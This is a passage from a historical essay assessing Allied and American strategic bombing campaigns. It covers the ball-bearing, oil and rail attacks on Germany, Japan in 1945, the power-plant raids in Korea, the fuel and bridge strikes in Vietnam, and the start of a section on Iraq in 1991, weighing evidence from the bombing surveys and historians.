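Speer and Hansell both thought the Allies had chosen the right target but given up too soon. After the war, Speer said that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. That is close to the three and a half to four months of supplies implied by the economists' 1943 estimates. Speer could not move the factories at once, which suggests that Germany was most vulnerable in the weeks after the first raid.

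However, the Eighth Air Force could not have kept up such attacks in 1943. Eaker did not have enough bombers for another large raid right after the August losses. Raids every two weeks for four months, each with losses like October's, would have lost about 480 bombers and 4,800 men. Anyone who makes this reply defends one of the American theory's five premises, the one about vital points, but concedes that bombers could not get through.

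Eaker's planners scheduled 300 bombers to attack Schweinfurt before July 1943 and none in the following nine months, although they planned repeat attacks on the fighter plant at Bremen in every later phase. They did write that a successful first strike on bearings would require immediate attacks on the rest of the industry. The RAF might have helped, but Air Chief Marshal Arthur Harris, who commanded its bombers, dismissed bearings as one of the "panacea targets" and did not attack Schweinfurt until after the American raid of February 1944.

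Speer is also a doubtful witness. He had built his reputation on rescuing German arms production, and a narrow escape made the rescue look more impressive. He had also misjudged the effect of bombing cities. After the RAF burned Hamburg in the summer of 1943, he told Hitler that more attacks like it might end the war quickly. The RAF then destroyed one major city after another, and Germany fought for almost two more years.

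Repeated raids in the autumn of 1943 would probably have deprived Germany of some weapons, but it is much less certain that they would have caused the complete standstill Speer described. Germany appears to have lost no more than about a third of its bearings at any time, so the campaign never showed what would happen once there were no inessential uses left to cut. The Allies could have tried to cause a deeper shortage in the second half of 1944, when they dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. But by then German officials had dispersed the bearing industry, and the American bombers had moved on to oil.

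## 1944 and 1945: attacks on German oil, railways and canals

The Allies had attacked Germany's oil before 1944, with little lasting effect. In 1943 about a quarter of German liquid fuel came from the Romanian oilfields at Ploesti and from Hungary. According to Air University's *Operation Tidal Wave Heroic but Ineffective*, the main result of a small American raid on Ploesti in June 1942 was that the defenders brought in more fighters and anti-aircraft guns, and organised teams to fight fires and disarm unexploded bombs.

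In January 1943 Allied leaders decided on a "knock out" blow against the refineries. On 1 August, 178 B-24 bombers flew a thousand miles from Libya to attack at low altitude, where crews had a better chance of hitting particular buildings. Fifty-four bombers failed to return and 310 men died, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Tidalwave* page.

The Air Force Historical Support Division's *Operation Tidalwave, the Low-level bombing of the Ploesti Oil Refineries* estimates that the raid temporarily removed 46 percent of Ploesti's annual production. History of War's *Operation Tidalwave, the low level attack on Ploesti, 1 August 1943* puts the loss at 42 percent of refining capacity and 40 percent of capacity for cracking, the process that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels such as petrol. Cracking took four to six months to recover. Refining recovered much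 sooner because the refineries had been running below capacity. According to the damage assessment on the American Air Museum's *Operation Tidal Wave* page, bombs wrecked two vital furnaces at the Astra Romana refinery but apparently missed its old distillation plant.

The bombers did not return until April 1944, and in the meantime Romanian oil deliveries to Germany rose. New raids and mines dropped in the Danube then reduced deliveries, and the Red Army ended them when it occupied Romania in August.

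### Petrol from coal

Germany's most important fuel source was 13 synthetic plants that made liquid fuel from coal. They supplied nearly all of its aviation petrol. In March 1944 American planners proposed attacking 14 synthetic plants and 13 refineries, and predicted that this would halve Axis oil production. The first raids came on 12 and 28 May. Most of the bombers then supported the invasion of France until some time after 6 June.

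According to the Survey reports reprinted by Air University Press, the plants produced an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month before the attacks, 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol fell 97 percent in five months, from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

AWPD-1, the American plan of 1941, forecast that Germany would lose nearly half of its petroleum by about September 1944. The date was right, but the loss was much larger than forecast.

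### The repair race at Leuna

The Survey reconstructed events at Leuna from the plant's records and from interviews with its managers.

| Raids on Leuna | What followed |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | Production stopped; partly running again in about ten days |
| 28 May | Stopped; restarted on 3 June and reached 75 percent of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | Stopped; restarted two days later and reached 53 percent on 19 July |
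| 20 July | Stopped for three days; reached 35 percent by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, 24 August, 11, 13 and 28 September, 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
| 2 November (a small raid) | Interrupted; reached 28 percent by 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | Mostly ineffective because of bad weather; 15 percent in January, held until nearly the end of the war |

The plant recovered most when the gap between raids was longest. It got back to 75 percent in the 40 days between the second and third raids, when the bombers were needed first for the invasion, but to only 53 and 35 percent in the shorter gaps that followed. It also seems to have become harder to repair. After each of the first four raids it restarted within about ten days, but after the raid of 29 July it was still shut when the bombers returned 26 days later. From late summer the Allies used reconnaissance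 photographs to time raids for when a plant was about to resume production.

Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity over the whole campaign. This took 22 raids, 6,552 bomber sorties and 18,328 tons of bombs. AWPD-1 had allowed about a sixth as many sorties per target.

Bombing accuracy at Leuna was poor even by the standards of the time. The plant had an effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, and the Allies often attacked in bad weather because they could not wait for clear skies. Across the oil campaign they made 651 attacks and dropped 208,566 tons of bombs, of which about 15 percent hit the intended targets, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*. The oil offensive is strong evidence for the value of choosing targets well and attacking them repeatedly, but much weaker evidence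 for what accurate bombing can do, because most of the bombs missed.

### Why Germany could not scatter the oil plants

Edmund Geilenberg, whom the government put in charge of repairs, had the same overriding claim on labour and materials as the official who had rescued the ball-bearing industry. But most of his 350,000 men worked on plants that were harder to move. Workers could load bearing machines onto lorries and restart them in a village hall, but a synthetic oil plant was a single chain of gas generators, compressors, high-pressure vessels and pipes. Workers at the bombed plants used to say that they finished rebuilding today and the bombers came back tomorrow. Geilenberg began building smaller and underground plants, but they were unfinished when the war ended.

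Germany also had few substitutes left for oil. Harrison points out that the synthetic plants were already a substitute, which Germany had built before the war in case a blockade cut off imported oil. He concludes that the oil campaign does not contradict Olson's theory.

Harrison also says that repeated bombing could have kept the oil plants shut, but that the Allies did not do this. Leuna was raided 22 times, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, at least for that plant. His claim is more plausible for June 1944, when Leuna had almost six weeks to recover.

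### From missing fuel to stranded tanks

From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced. Stocks covered the difference, and in about six months they were almost gone.

The German air force felt the shortage first. On 6 June 1944 British codebreakers delivered an intercepted message reporting that attacks on the synthetic plants and Ploesti had left the Germans with too little fuel for training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*. In August the Germans cut the final running-in time for new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and cut pilot training again. If all of September's aviation petrol had gone to that month's record 3,375 new fighters, each would have had about a ton and a half, or roughly five full tanks.

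With fewer trained pilots, Germany shot down fewer bombers, which made the next raids easier. The raids also cut the supply of nitrogen for explosives. Eventually, anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only when bombers were attacking the site the crews were guarding and they were sure of a hit.

Tank production was a poor measure of the bombing's effect on the German army because it did not reflect fuel shortages. Production peaked in December 1944, at 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles. That month the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel to complete the operation, counting on capturing Allied stocks. It failed to capture them and lost many armoured units when they ran out of petrol. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Red Army, but the tanks ran out of fuel and the Red Army overran them.

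The Survey's account of these battles relies partly on German commanders, who may have preferred to blame their defeats on a lack of petrol. It acknowledges that combat losses and transport problems also slowed the armoured divisions in the summer of 1944. A separate British investigation argued that bombing the railways did more than bombing the oil plants to cause the final collapse of fuel supplies, because it stopped the remaining stocks from being distributed.

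### Railways, canals and coal

Germany entered the war with an excellent railway system, better maintained than America's and with more lines and yards than it needed. Rivers and canals carried between 21 and 26 percent of freight, and lorries carried less than 3 percent. AWPD-1 was therefore right about the importance of the canals, but wrong to assume that the railways were already at capacity. The Survey found no serious decline in traffic from raids before September 1944.

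In September and October the Allies attacked on a far larger scale, hitting bridges, track, moving trains and marshalling yards, where workers sort freight cars into trains. Germany loaded about 900,000 freight cars in the week ending 19 August, 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas, and 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945. After that the railways were too disorganised to keep useful statistics.

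Bombers disabled the canals more quickly. On 23 September they cut the Dortmund-Ems and Mittelland canals, which linked the Ruhr, the main industrial region, to the north coast and central Germany. On 14 October a bomb at Cologne by chance set off a demolition charge that the Germans had placed on a bridge, and the wreckage blocked the Rhine.

Mixed freight such as components was disrupted first because it had to pass through the marshalling yards. Coal shipments were less affected but mattered more, since the whole economy ran on coal. Early in 1944 the railways supplied 21,400 coal cars a day in the Essen district, where most of the Ruhr's coal traffic originated. The figure fell to 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945, and by February almost no coal was leaving the Ruhr. The railways also burned coal, and although they confiscated coal they were carrying, their stocks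 shrank from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. In southern Germany locomotives stood idle for lack of coal.

As in the illustrative model of stocks and repairs, the damage took time to reduce output. Total output held up fairly well through November, then fell sharply in nearly every industry from December. Steel production dropped from 2.57 million tons in July to 1 million in December, mainly because of lost territory and damage to transport and to gas, water and electricity supplies, and much less because of damage to the furnaces. Some German industries still ended the war with generous stocks of steel, and the steel shortage had no time to become decisive while the rest of the economy was failing too.

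### Testing the effect of the railway raids

The British investigators tried to separate the effect of the bombing from everything else that was going wrong. Their team, the British Bombing Survey Unit, compared monthly loadings in 31 railway districts during 1944. As Harrison explains, this was an early use of the method that economists now call differences-in-differences:

effect of bombing = (change in bombed districts) − (change in unbombed districts).

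Loadings fell steeply from August in the 23 bombed districts and not at all in the other eight. If a general shortage of wagons or workers had caused the decline, loadings should have fallen in both groups.

This is better evidence than most claims about bombing have. But it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the bombing, which is doubtful if the bombed districts were also the ones nearest the advancing armies. The team then linked railway traffic to armaments production, which fell one or two months after loadings did. That link relies on ten monthly figures from a period when most things in Germany were declining.

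The investigators also had a stake in the findings. Solly Zuckerman, the scientist who led the British team, had been responsible for the wartime plan to bomb the railways of occupied France. The larger American team thought that the Allies should have attacked oil earlier and more often. But both teams ranked oil and transport above every other target system.

Harrison gives a persuasive reason why transport was different. He compares an economy to a network that repairs itself, because when one factory fails, others send what is missing by rail and canal. Cutting one bridge only causes a detour, but cutting many at once prevents the substitution that had saved the ball-bearing industry.

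Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, divide the campaign into three phases. They measure lost output as the gap between actual and potential armaments production, on an index that starts at 100 in early 1942 and peaks above 300 in the summer of 1944.

| Phase | Bombs on economic targets per quarter (tons) | Of which on transport (tons) | Armaments output lost per quarter (index points) |
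|---|---|---|---|
| Until spring 1943 | 7,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Spring 1943 to mid-1944 | 81,000 | 27,000 | 16 |
| From mid-1944 | 285,000 | 113,000 | 123 |

Between the second and third phases, bombing increased about three and a half times, while lost output increased nearly eight times. Harrison and Voth think that by the third phase civilians could not absorb any more of the damage. They call this a conjecture, and three rows of figures are too few to prove it. The loss might also have grown because the Allies had started bombing better targets.

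### The power stations that nobody targeted

The Tactical School and AWPD-1 had put electric power first, but the Allies never made it a target system. Planners debated the idea at length and rejected it, partly because they believed Germany's grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another.

The Survey concluded that Allied planners had been wrong about Germany's power system. Germany was short of electricity from the start of the war, and secret minutes of its Central Planning Committee show that officials feared the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. Power stations were also slow and difficult to repair. The investigators calculated that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity, close to AWPD-1's forecast of 40 percent for 50 targets.

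At AWPD-1's rate of 1,080 sorties per target, hitting all 45 targets would have taken about 49,000 sorties, or 3 percent of those that Allied bombers flew in the European war. At Leuna's rate, it would have taken 295,000, about a fifth. Leuna was exceptionally well defended, so the number needed would probably have been somewhere in between.

The investigators' claim that attacks on power stations would have had "serious results" is plausible, but the Allies never tested it. German officials' fears are not conclusive evidence, as Speer's alarm after Hamburg showed, and rationing could have softened the loss. The case for bombing power stations still looks stronger than the case for bombing bearing factories did in 1943, mainly because electricity is hard to store and a power station can't be relocated.

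### How decisive was it?

The Survey called the transport attack "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". It also found that German leaders worried far more about attacks on basic industries and services, such as oil, steel, power and transport, than about attacks on weapons factories or cities. This supports the Tactical School's view that some systems matter more because everything else depends on them.

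Galbraith remembered its findings very differently. In his American Heritage essay *Bombs Away*, he repeats his criticism of the raids on bearing and aircraft plants, and adds that the burning of Hamburg eased the labour shortage because workers from wrecked banks, shops and restaurants became available to the shipyards. He says these conclusions were ignored because the air force found them "deeply inimical to its mission".

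Galbraith is mostly right about the campaigns he mentions, but he leaves out the attacks on oil and transport, which are the strongest evidence against his view. His dissent is stronger as a criticism of how the Allies used most of their bombs. By Harrison's figures, oil received only 11 percent of the tonnage that the strategic air forces dropped on Axis Europe, and transport 27 percent. Raids on whole towns took 31 percent. British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing, and found that the raids had reduced war production by about 6 percent. In Germany as a whole, air attack killed at least 305,000 civilians.

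Defenders of the campaign reply that it also drew German forces away from the front. Speer estimated that in 1944 air defence used between 20% and 50% of Germany's output of guns, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic equipment. But each side lost around 40,000 aircraft, and the Allied ones were generally more expensive and carried larger crews. Harrison concludes that the exchange favoured Germany, and that the Allies could sustain it because they were richer.

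The historian Phillips O'Brien gives air power more credit because he counts the weapons that never reached a battle, including those never built, lost in the factories or lost on the way to the front. He argues that by 1944 only a minority of German and Japanese war potential reached the battlefield. Harrison quotes an example from the Survey in which all but 92 of the 1,000 aircraft from one factory were destroyed on the airfield. In the later months of the war, Germany also lost up to a quarter of its new aircraft on delivery flights. These losses help to explain why record fighter production put so few fighters in the air. But much of the loss O'Brien counts came from accidents and from fighting in the air and at sea, so it supports the case for air power in general more than the theory of vital targets.

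Pape counts the bombing of Germany as a failure because Germany did not give in before Allied armies overran it. Harrison replies that winning by bombing alone was "sometimes a hope, never a plan", and that shortening a war is hardly a failure. He is a little too generous to the planners, since AWPD-1 did say that an invasion might prove unnecessary. But the strategy the Allies adopted relied on an invasion, and by that standard the bombing succeeded, though with enormous losses.

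### Bombing and combat as complements

Harrison describes economic warfare and combat as strategic complements, meaning that more of one increases what the other can achieve. If they were substitutes, a country with enough bombers would need fewer soldiers. He concedes that the relationship is hard to demonstrate directly, but the events of 1944 illustrate it well.

Fighters had to defeat the German air force before bombers could attack oil and railways by day. American bombers could reach southern Germany from Foggia only after ground troops captured southern Italy. The railway offensive grew in September 1944 as the Allies took control of France. The bombing also helped the ground troops, because fuel shortages stranded tanks that Allied and Soviet soldiers would otherwise have had to fight.

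Bombing reduced German fuel production while the Allied and Soviet armies kept German fuel use high, and together they drained the country's stocks. If Germany had faced only bombers, it could have parked most of its tanks and lorries, and the same stocks would have lasted much longer. Attacks on oil therefore do the most harm when the enemy has to keep its forces moving.

Economic collapse did not make the German government surrender, either. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks. Germany surrendered just under eight weeks later, but only after enemy armies had occupied most of the country. Bombing did encourage some resistance, though resistance groups never came close to removing the regime. Harrison and Voth describe research by Maja Adena and colleagues on 911 German cities. It found that in cities bombed at least once, the chance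 of a resistance group becoming active was 17.6 percent in a month with a raid and 7.6 percent in a month without one.

The attacks on oil and transport were therefore decisive in combination. Without them Germany would very probably still have lost, because the Red Army was already advancing and the Allies were far stronger economically, but the war would have lasted longer, though how much longer is a guess, and more soldiers would have died. Harrison and Voth dismiss the hope that destroying a few critical industries would halt war production as a wartime "wish dream". That seems right for ball bearings but too harsh for oil, where the bombers did nearly halt production and the mistake was to expect a quick surrender.

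### Japan in 1945

Japan is the best candidate for a war that bombing decided alone, because it surrendered without an invasion of its home islands, but too many things happened at once to tell. By August 1945 submarines, aircraft and mines had sunk or disabled 8.9 million of the 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping that Japan had at some point in the war, and its oil imports had stopped. The Survey estimated that this blockade would have cut war production by 40 to 50 percent even without air raids on Japan, and that bombers were often wrecking refineries and steel mills that had nothing left to process. High-altitude raids on aircraft factories had put fewer than 10 percent of their bombs in the target area, so from March 1945 the Americans mostly burned cities instead. The Survey thought that cutting the railways would have worked better, and that Azon guided bombs, an early precision-guided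 weapon, could have done it with a sixth of the 650 sorties that ordinary bombs required. The atomic bombs fell on 6 and 9 August, and the Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August. Japan's war council remained split three to three over the terms of surrender until the emperor intervened. The Survey's investigators believed that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or an invasion. That may be true, but their judgment relies on the blockade and air supremacy, which the Allies had gained through more than three years of fighting at sea and on the Pacific islands.

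## 1950 to 1972: bombing power plants and fuel stores in Korea and Vietnam

American commanders in North Korea tested the Tactical School's first choice of target, electric power, which the Allies had never tested in Germany. By the spring of 1952 the front had hardly moved for months, and the armistice talks at Panmunjom had stalled. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Second Korean Winter*, the United Nations air commanders decided to put pressure on the Communist negotiators by attacking targets they had spared or neglected. That summer General James Van Fleet, who led the US Eighth Army, suggested that more air pressure might force a truce, Time reported.

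### Korea's hydroelectric plants

On 23 June, 342 fighter-bombers attacked four hydroelectric systems. One plant, Suiho on the Yalu River, also supplied Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Two weeks later, the CIA's *The Yalu Bombings* (1952) estimated that these and follow-up raids had knocked out 90 percent of North Korea's generating capacity. AWPD-1 had predicted that Germany would collapse after losing 40 percent of its capacity, but that prediction also assumed the loss of much of its oil and transport.

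Industry suffered on both sides of the border. Manchuria was already short of power. The ports of Dairen and Port Arthur, with some of China's largest factories, had depended on Suiho since Dairen's own power station went to the Soviet Union. The blackout affected the Communist armies much less because they got most of their weapons from abroad. The CIA (1952) cited messages in which one unit complained that it could not do construction work and another that it would have no power for its transmitter until 20 July. The airfield at Antung, on the Chinese bank of the Yalu, had standby generators.

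Repairs took weeks rather than years. In August the CIA (1952) thought Suiho might regain its earlier output by the 23rd, two months after the first raid. The bombs had wrecked transformers and other surface equipment, but the generators were deep inside the dam and survived, much as the machine tools at Schweinfurt had.

The CIA's analysts had predicted that the raids would curtail industry without seriously changing Communist military plans, and that the net effect on the armistice talks "may be small". They thought any extra bargaining power might be partly offset by the anger of friendly governments, which the United States had not consulted. They seem to have been right. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July 1953, thirteen months after the raids. Stalin had died by then, and the fighting and bombing had continued, so it is hard to credit the raids with more than a small part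 of the result.

### Why planners chose North Vietnam's fuel

North Vietnam had even less industry to bomb. The United States began bombing it regularly in 1965, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, to make it stop supporting the Communist forces fighting the American-backed government in South Vietnam. Modern industry produced about 12 percent of the North's national product, according to *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, at first found only eight industrial sites worth listing as targets. Most weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and the CIA described the country as a "logistic funnel" through which they passed south.

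Fuel seemed to be the exception because North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries, and nearly all its fuel came from the Soviet Union by tanker through one port, Haiphong. Thirteen sites held 97 percent of its fuel storage capacity. In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs argued that attacking the fuel system would hamper military transport more than attacking any other target system, and that it would recover very poorly.

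The Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of a secret Defense Department history that became public in 1971, records that in late March 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked President Lyndon Johnson to approve strikes on seven fuel storage sites. McNamara said these made up 70 to 80 percent of North Vietnam's storage facilities. He predicted that the country would eventually run short of fuel, though perhaps not soon, and gave no deadline. He also said the strikes should make its leaders worry about supplying their troops in the South, but he did not expect them to change their policy unless they came to think they had little chance of winning there.

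Rostow, by now Johnson's national security adviser, was more optimistic because he remembered the German oil campaign. He argued in May that fuel reserves are less useful than they look, since most of the fuel is already committed to the supply lines, and that Germany's fighters and tanks had suffered soon after its central sources dried up. He admitted that simple analogies were dangerous, and said that for decisive results the bombers would have to "cut clean through" the system and "hold the cut". That would be hard to do in North Vietnam, because its fuel came from refineries in countries that the United States was anxious not to fight, whereas Germany had made much of its fuel in plants that the Allies could bomb.

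Planners already had figures that gave them reason to doubt the strikes would work. A study by the Joint Chiefs' staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put North Vietnam's storage capacity at 179,000 tons and its needs at 32,000, so bombers would have had to destroy 82 percent of the capacity before the country ran short. Destroying every tank on McNamara's list would still have left between 36,000 and 54,000 tons, more than the country needed. The study nevertheless concluded that the strikes would reduce military transport.

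CIA analysts advised on 8 June that losing the main storage sites would not by itself stop North Vietnam from supporting essential war activities. In another paper that month, the CIA estimated that the country could make its stocks last 90 days by cutting non-essential uses while it arranged new deliveries, probably by rail from China.

### Tanks, barges and drums

Johnson put off the decision for three months, probably because of a political crisis in South Vietnam, several attempts to start peace talks and the fear of bringing China into the war. The bombers attacked on 29 June. They lost one aircraft and appeared to have destroyed all of the large Hanoi tank farm and about 80 percent of the one at Haiphong. The deputy commander of the Seventh Air Force called it the most important strike of the war. Time's *The War* estimated that the remaining fuel would last eight weeks unless the bombers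 returned. In July Johnson gave the "strangulation" of the fuel system first priority, so the bombing resumed.

By the end of July the bombers had destroyed 70 percent of the capacity at the large sites, but only 7 percent at the small, scattered ones. The Pentagon Papers give enough figures to follow what happened to the rest.

| Fuel storage capacity in 1966 (tons) | Large sites | Dispersed sites | Total |
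|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | about 155,000 | about 30,000 | 185,000 |
| End of July | about 50,000 | about 25,000 | 75,000 |
| End of the year | 26,000 | 58,000 to 68,000 | 84,000 to 94,000 |

The split in the first row follows from the shares destroyed. Total capacity seems to have grown in the second half of the year because North Vietnam added small sites faster than the Americans destroyed large ones. Some of the apparent growth may only reflect analysts finding more of the small sites. Either way, capacity was always at least twice the 32,000 tons the country needed.

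The raids heavily damaged the oil docks at Haiphong, but tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night. Small boats then took the fuel along inland waterways to hundreds of hidden sites. More fuel arrived already packed in drums, which workers could scatter along the roads. North Vietnam had started preparing in the summer of 1965 by importing extra fuel and burying small tanks. Pilots now had to find and bomb many small dumps, losing more aircraft and using more munitions. In September 1966 Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, shifted the emphasis of the bombing away from fuel.

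### The verdict on the fuel campaign

That same month, after Time's eight weeks had passed, the CIA and the DIA reported no evidence of a fuel shortage in North Vietnam.

The strongest criticism came from JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the Pentagon through the Institute for Defense Analyses. They concluded that by July 1966 the whole bombing campaign had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. They pointed out that the trucks carrying supplies through Laos used less than 5 percent of the fuel North Vietnam consumed, and that the Communist forces in the South needed none of it. If North Vietnam gave those trucks priority, it could lose 90 percent of its fuel and still have twice as much as they needed. Olson's argument about inessential uses applied even more strongly to North Vietnam than to Germany.

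Foreign aid, which the bombers could not reach, was worth far more than the damage they did to North Vietnam. JASON's first report estimated the damage by mid-July 1966 at about $86 million, while Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 alone came to between $250 million and $400 million. Its second report, in 1967, found that aid since the bombing began had been worth more than four times the losses. The bombing also helped to bring in aid. In July 1966 North Vietnam's president, Ho Chi Minh, used the fuel strikes to appeal to China for more.

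The bombing did burden North Vietnam, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations acknowledged. By 1968 between 475,000 and 600,000 civilians were repairing damage, and 110,000 soldiers were working in air defence. But a Pentagon study found that normal population growth met 90 percent of the country's manpower needs. Many of the repair workers came from rural areas where there was too little work. An American estimate put civilian deaths at about 52,000.

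In January 1967 McNamara told senators that North Vietnam was probably importing as much fuel as if the Americans had never bombed Haiphong's docks. By then he was backing an alternative the JASON scientists had proposed, a barrier of mines and acoustic sensors across the infiltration routes, with aircraft on call to bomb whatever the sensors detected. The scientists allowed for adaptation better than the fuel planners had. They expected North Vietnam to learn to cope with the first version, perhaps quickly, and said the Americans would have to keep improving it.

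### Did restrictions ruin the campaign?

Many officers blamed the politicians. A CIA report of March 1966 supported them, noting that the bombing rules protected almost 80 percent of North Vietnam's modern industry and gave it time to adjust between raids. The complaint is partly fair. Seven months passed between the Joint Chiefs' proposal and the first major fuel strike, newspapers speculated about the strike, and a reporter obtained the plan five days before the bombers flew. An attack in November 1965 would have caught more of the fuel still in large tanks.

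Closing the harbours alone probably would not have caused a lasting shortage. In February 1966 the intelligence agencies estimated that North Vietnam could solve its import problem within a few weeks by unloading fuel in southern China and moving it on by rail, lorry and coastal boat. To sustain Rostow's cut, the Americans would have had to close the harbours and the land routes together. In a 1969 government review, summarised by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, officials still disagreed about whether that would work. The Joint Chiefs thought that stopping all imports by sea and heavily bombing the land routes through Laos and Cambodia would leave North Vietnam too short of supplies to keep fighting, but the CIA and the defense secretary's office thought that overland routes alone could carry enough. Johnson never let the military try the Joint Chiefs' approach. His successor,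 Richard Nixon, mined the harbours in May 1972.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The bridge at Thanh Hoa, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, carried an important supply route over the Song Ma river. On 3 April 1965, 79 American aircraft attacked it and failed to bring it down, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge*. Later raids sometimes damaged the bridge but never put it out of use permanently. Air University counts 873 unsuccessful sorties and at least 11 aircraft lost, while an Associated Press report in Pacific Stars and Stripes, *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972), gives more than 1,000 attacks and 30 losses.

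Officials told the Associated Press that a seven-foot-wide bridge was hard to destroy with ordinary bombs that had a margin of error of 150 feet. If that means half the bombs landed within 150 feet of the aiming point, about one in 46 would have landed on a strip seven feet wide. Even a direct hit might not have destroyed the bridge, because its abutments were heavily reinforced.

An aircrew guides a laser-guided bomb by shining a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and movable fins steer the bomb towards it. At the Thanh Hoa bridge, F-4 Phantoms dropped nine 3,000-pound laser-guided bombs, which repeatedly struck the same spot and destroyed the western abutment. The Associated Press dated the successful attack to 12 May 1972 and reported 16 aircraft and no losses. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *27 Apr 1972* gives the earlier date and 12 aircraft.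 There were probably two raids, the first of which only damaged the bridge. Counting both, it took 28 sorties to bring the bridge down after at least 873 had failed.

On 25 May, laser-guided bombs brought down six of the 11 spans of another bridge, the Lang Giai bridge on the railway from Hanoi to China, according to AP and UPI's *U.S. Jets Wreck Vital Rail Bridge* (1972). An air force spokesman said this would make it harder to supply the Communist troops invading the South.

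Losing the Thanh Hoa bridge seems to have affected the war much less than the years of effort to destroy it suggest. North Vietnam had been using fords, ferries and bypasses around broken bridges since the 1960s. Its army had also begun a major invasion of the South, the Easter Offensive, on 30 March, so troops and supplies had been moving for about six weeks before the bridge fell. Guided bombs had made one of the five premises behind the American theory of the 1930s true, that bombers could hit their targets, but they did not make the bridge any harder to bypass.

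### Punishment and denial

Pape's theory helps to explain why bombing might have worked better in 1972 than in 1966. In the account given in SAASS Wiki's *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)*, punishment raises the costs or risks to civilians, while denial uses military means to stop a country from achieving its goal. Pape expresses a government's choice as

value of resisting = (benefit of winning × chance of winning) − (cost of resisting × chance of suffering it),

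and expects it to concede when the result falls below zero. Punishment works on the second term, denial on the chance of winning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to a government, its chance of winning is 60 percent and its expected costs are 30. Resistance is then worth 30. An attacker can bring that to zero either by doubling the costs or by halving the chance of winning, which is denial. Pape prefers denial because of the historical record, in which governments have usually put up with great civilian suffering for goals they care about, and not because of the formula.

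Rolling Thunder did little to raise the cost of the war for North Vietnam or reduce its chance of winning. The country's allies paid for much of the damage, and the guerrilla war needed few supplies from the North. In 1972 North Vietnam was attacking with tanks and heavy artillery, which need far more fuel and ammunition. In an October 1972 study, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations expected North Vietnam to adapt again but thought its capacity for this kind of warfare might fall considerably.

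Clodfelter, in *The Limits of Air Power*, argues that the 1972 bombing worked better for this reason, and also because Nixon had narrower aims than Johnson and imposed fewer limits. The bombing consisted of two campaigns, Linebacker I from May to October and Linebacker II in December. According to *Breaker of Armies*, an article in *International Security*, neither campaign did much to stop the offensive or win concessions, and American air power mattered most when it directly supported troops in battle. Such support is still denial in Pape's sense, but on this account bombing bridges in the North contributed little.

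### The December raids and the Paris agreement

By October 1972 American and North Vietnamese negotiators had drafted a peace agreement, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. The talks broke down in December, and from the 18th to the 29th American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong. Negotiators met again on 8 January 1973, and the parties signed the agreement in Paris on 27 January.

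Those who credit the raids argue that eleven days of heavy bombing produced a settlement after years of limited bombing had failed to. They add that the raids also signaled to Thieu that the United States would enforce an agreement after its troops had left, which he had reason to doubt. The second argument is stronger, because Thieu's objections had blocked the October draft.

Linebacker II may well have hastened the signing, but the January terms were close to those of October and still allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in the South. Any pressure on Hanoi therefore produced few new concessions. The raids were not decisive alone, since they came after years of ground fighting and the failure of the Easter Offensive, and North Vietnam went on to conquer the South in 1975. They are also weak evidence about precision weapons, because most of the bombs were unguided and dropped by B-52s.

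## 1991 to 2003: laser-guided bombs in Iraq and Serbia

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991 after 39 days of bombing and four days of ground fighting. By then two of the five premises behind the American theory of the 1930s, that bombers would get through and that their bombs would hit, had largely come true. The coalition had thousands of laser-guided bombs and the F-117, an aircraft that radar could barely detect. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University, counts about 38 combat aircraft lost to Iraqi air defences, fewer than one for every thousand bombing sorties. The Eighth Air Force had lost one bomber in five over Schweinfurt in October 1943. The war therefore tested the other three premises, about vital points, repair and economic collapse.

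### Warden's five rings

Colonel John Warden led the Pentagon group that drafted the first plan for bombing Iraq. He pictured a country at war as five concentric rings, with its leadership at the centre, then key production such as electricity and refined oil, then transport and other infrastructure, then the population, and the armed forces on the outside. Armies had usually had to fight their way in from the edge. Warden thought aircraft could start at the centre and strike so many inner targets at once that the government would be unable to function. The plan was to send the population messages that the war was with the regime, and not to bomb them.

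Warden said that Hansell and the 1945 bombing survey had influenced him, and his rings closely resemble the industrial web. West finds the two theories more alike than different. One difference that matters for judging the results is that the Tactical School's instructors expected hardship to turn civilians against the war, whereas Warden wanted to stop leaders from governing.

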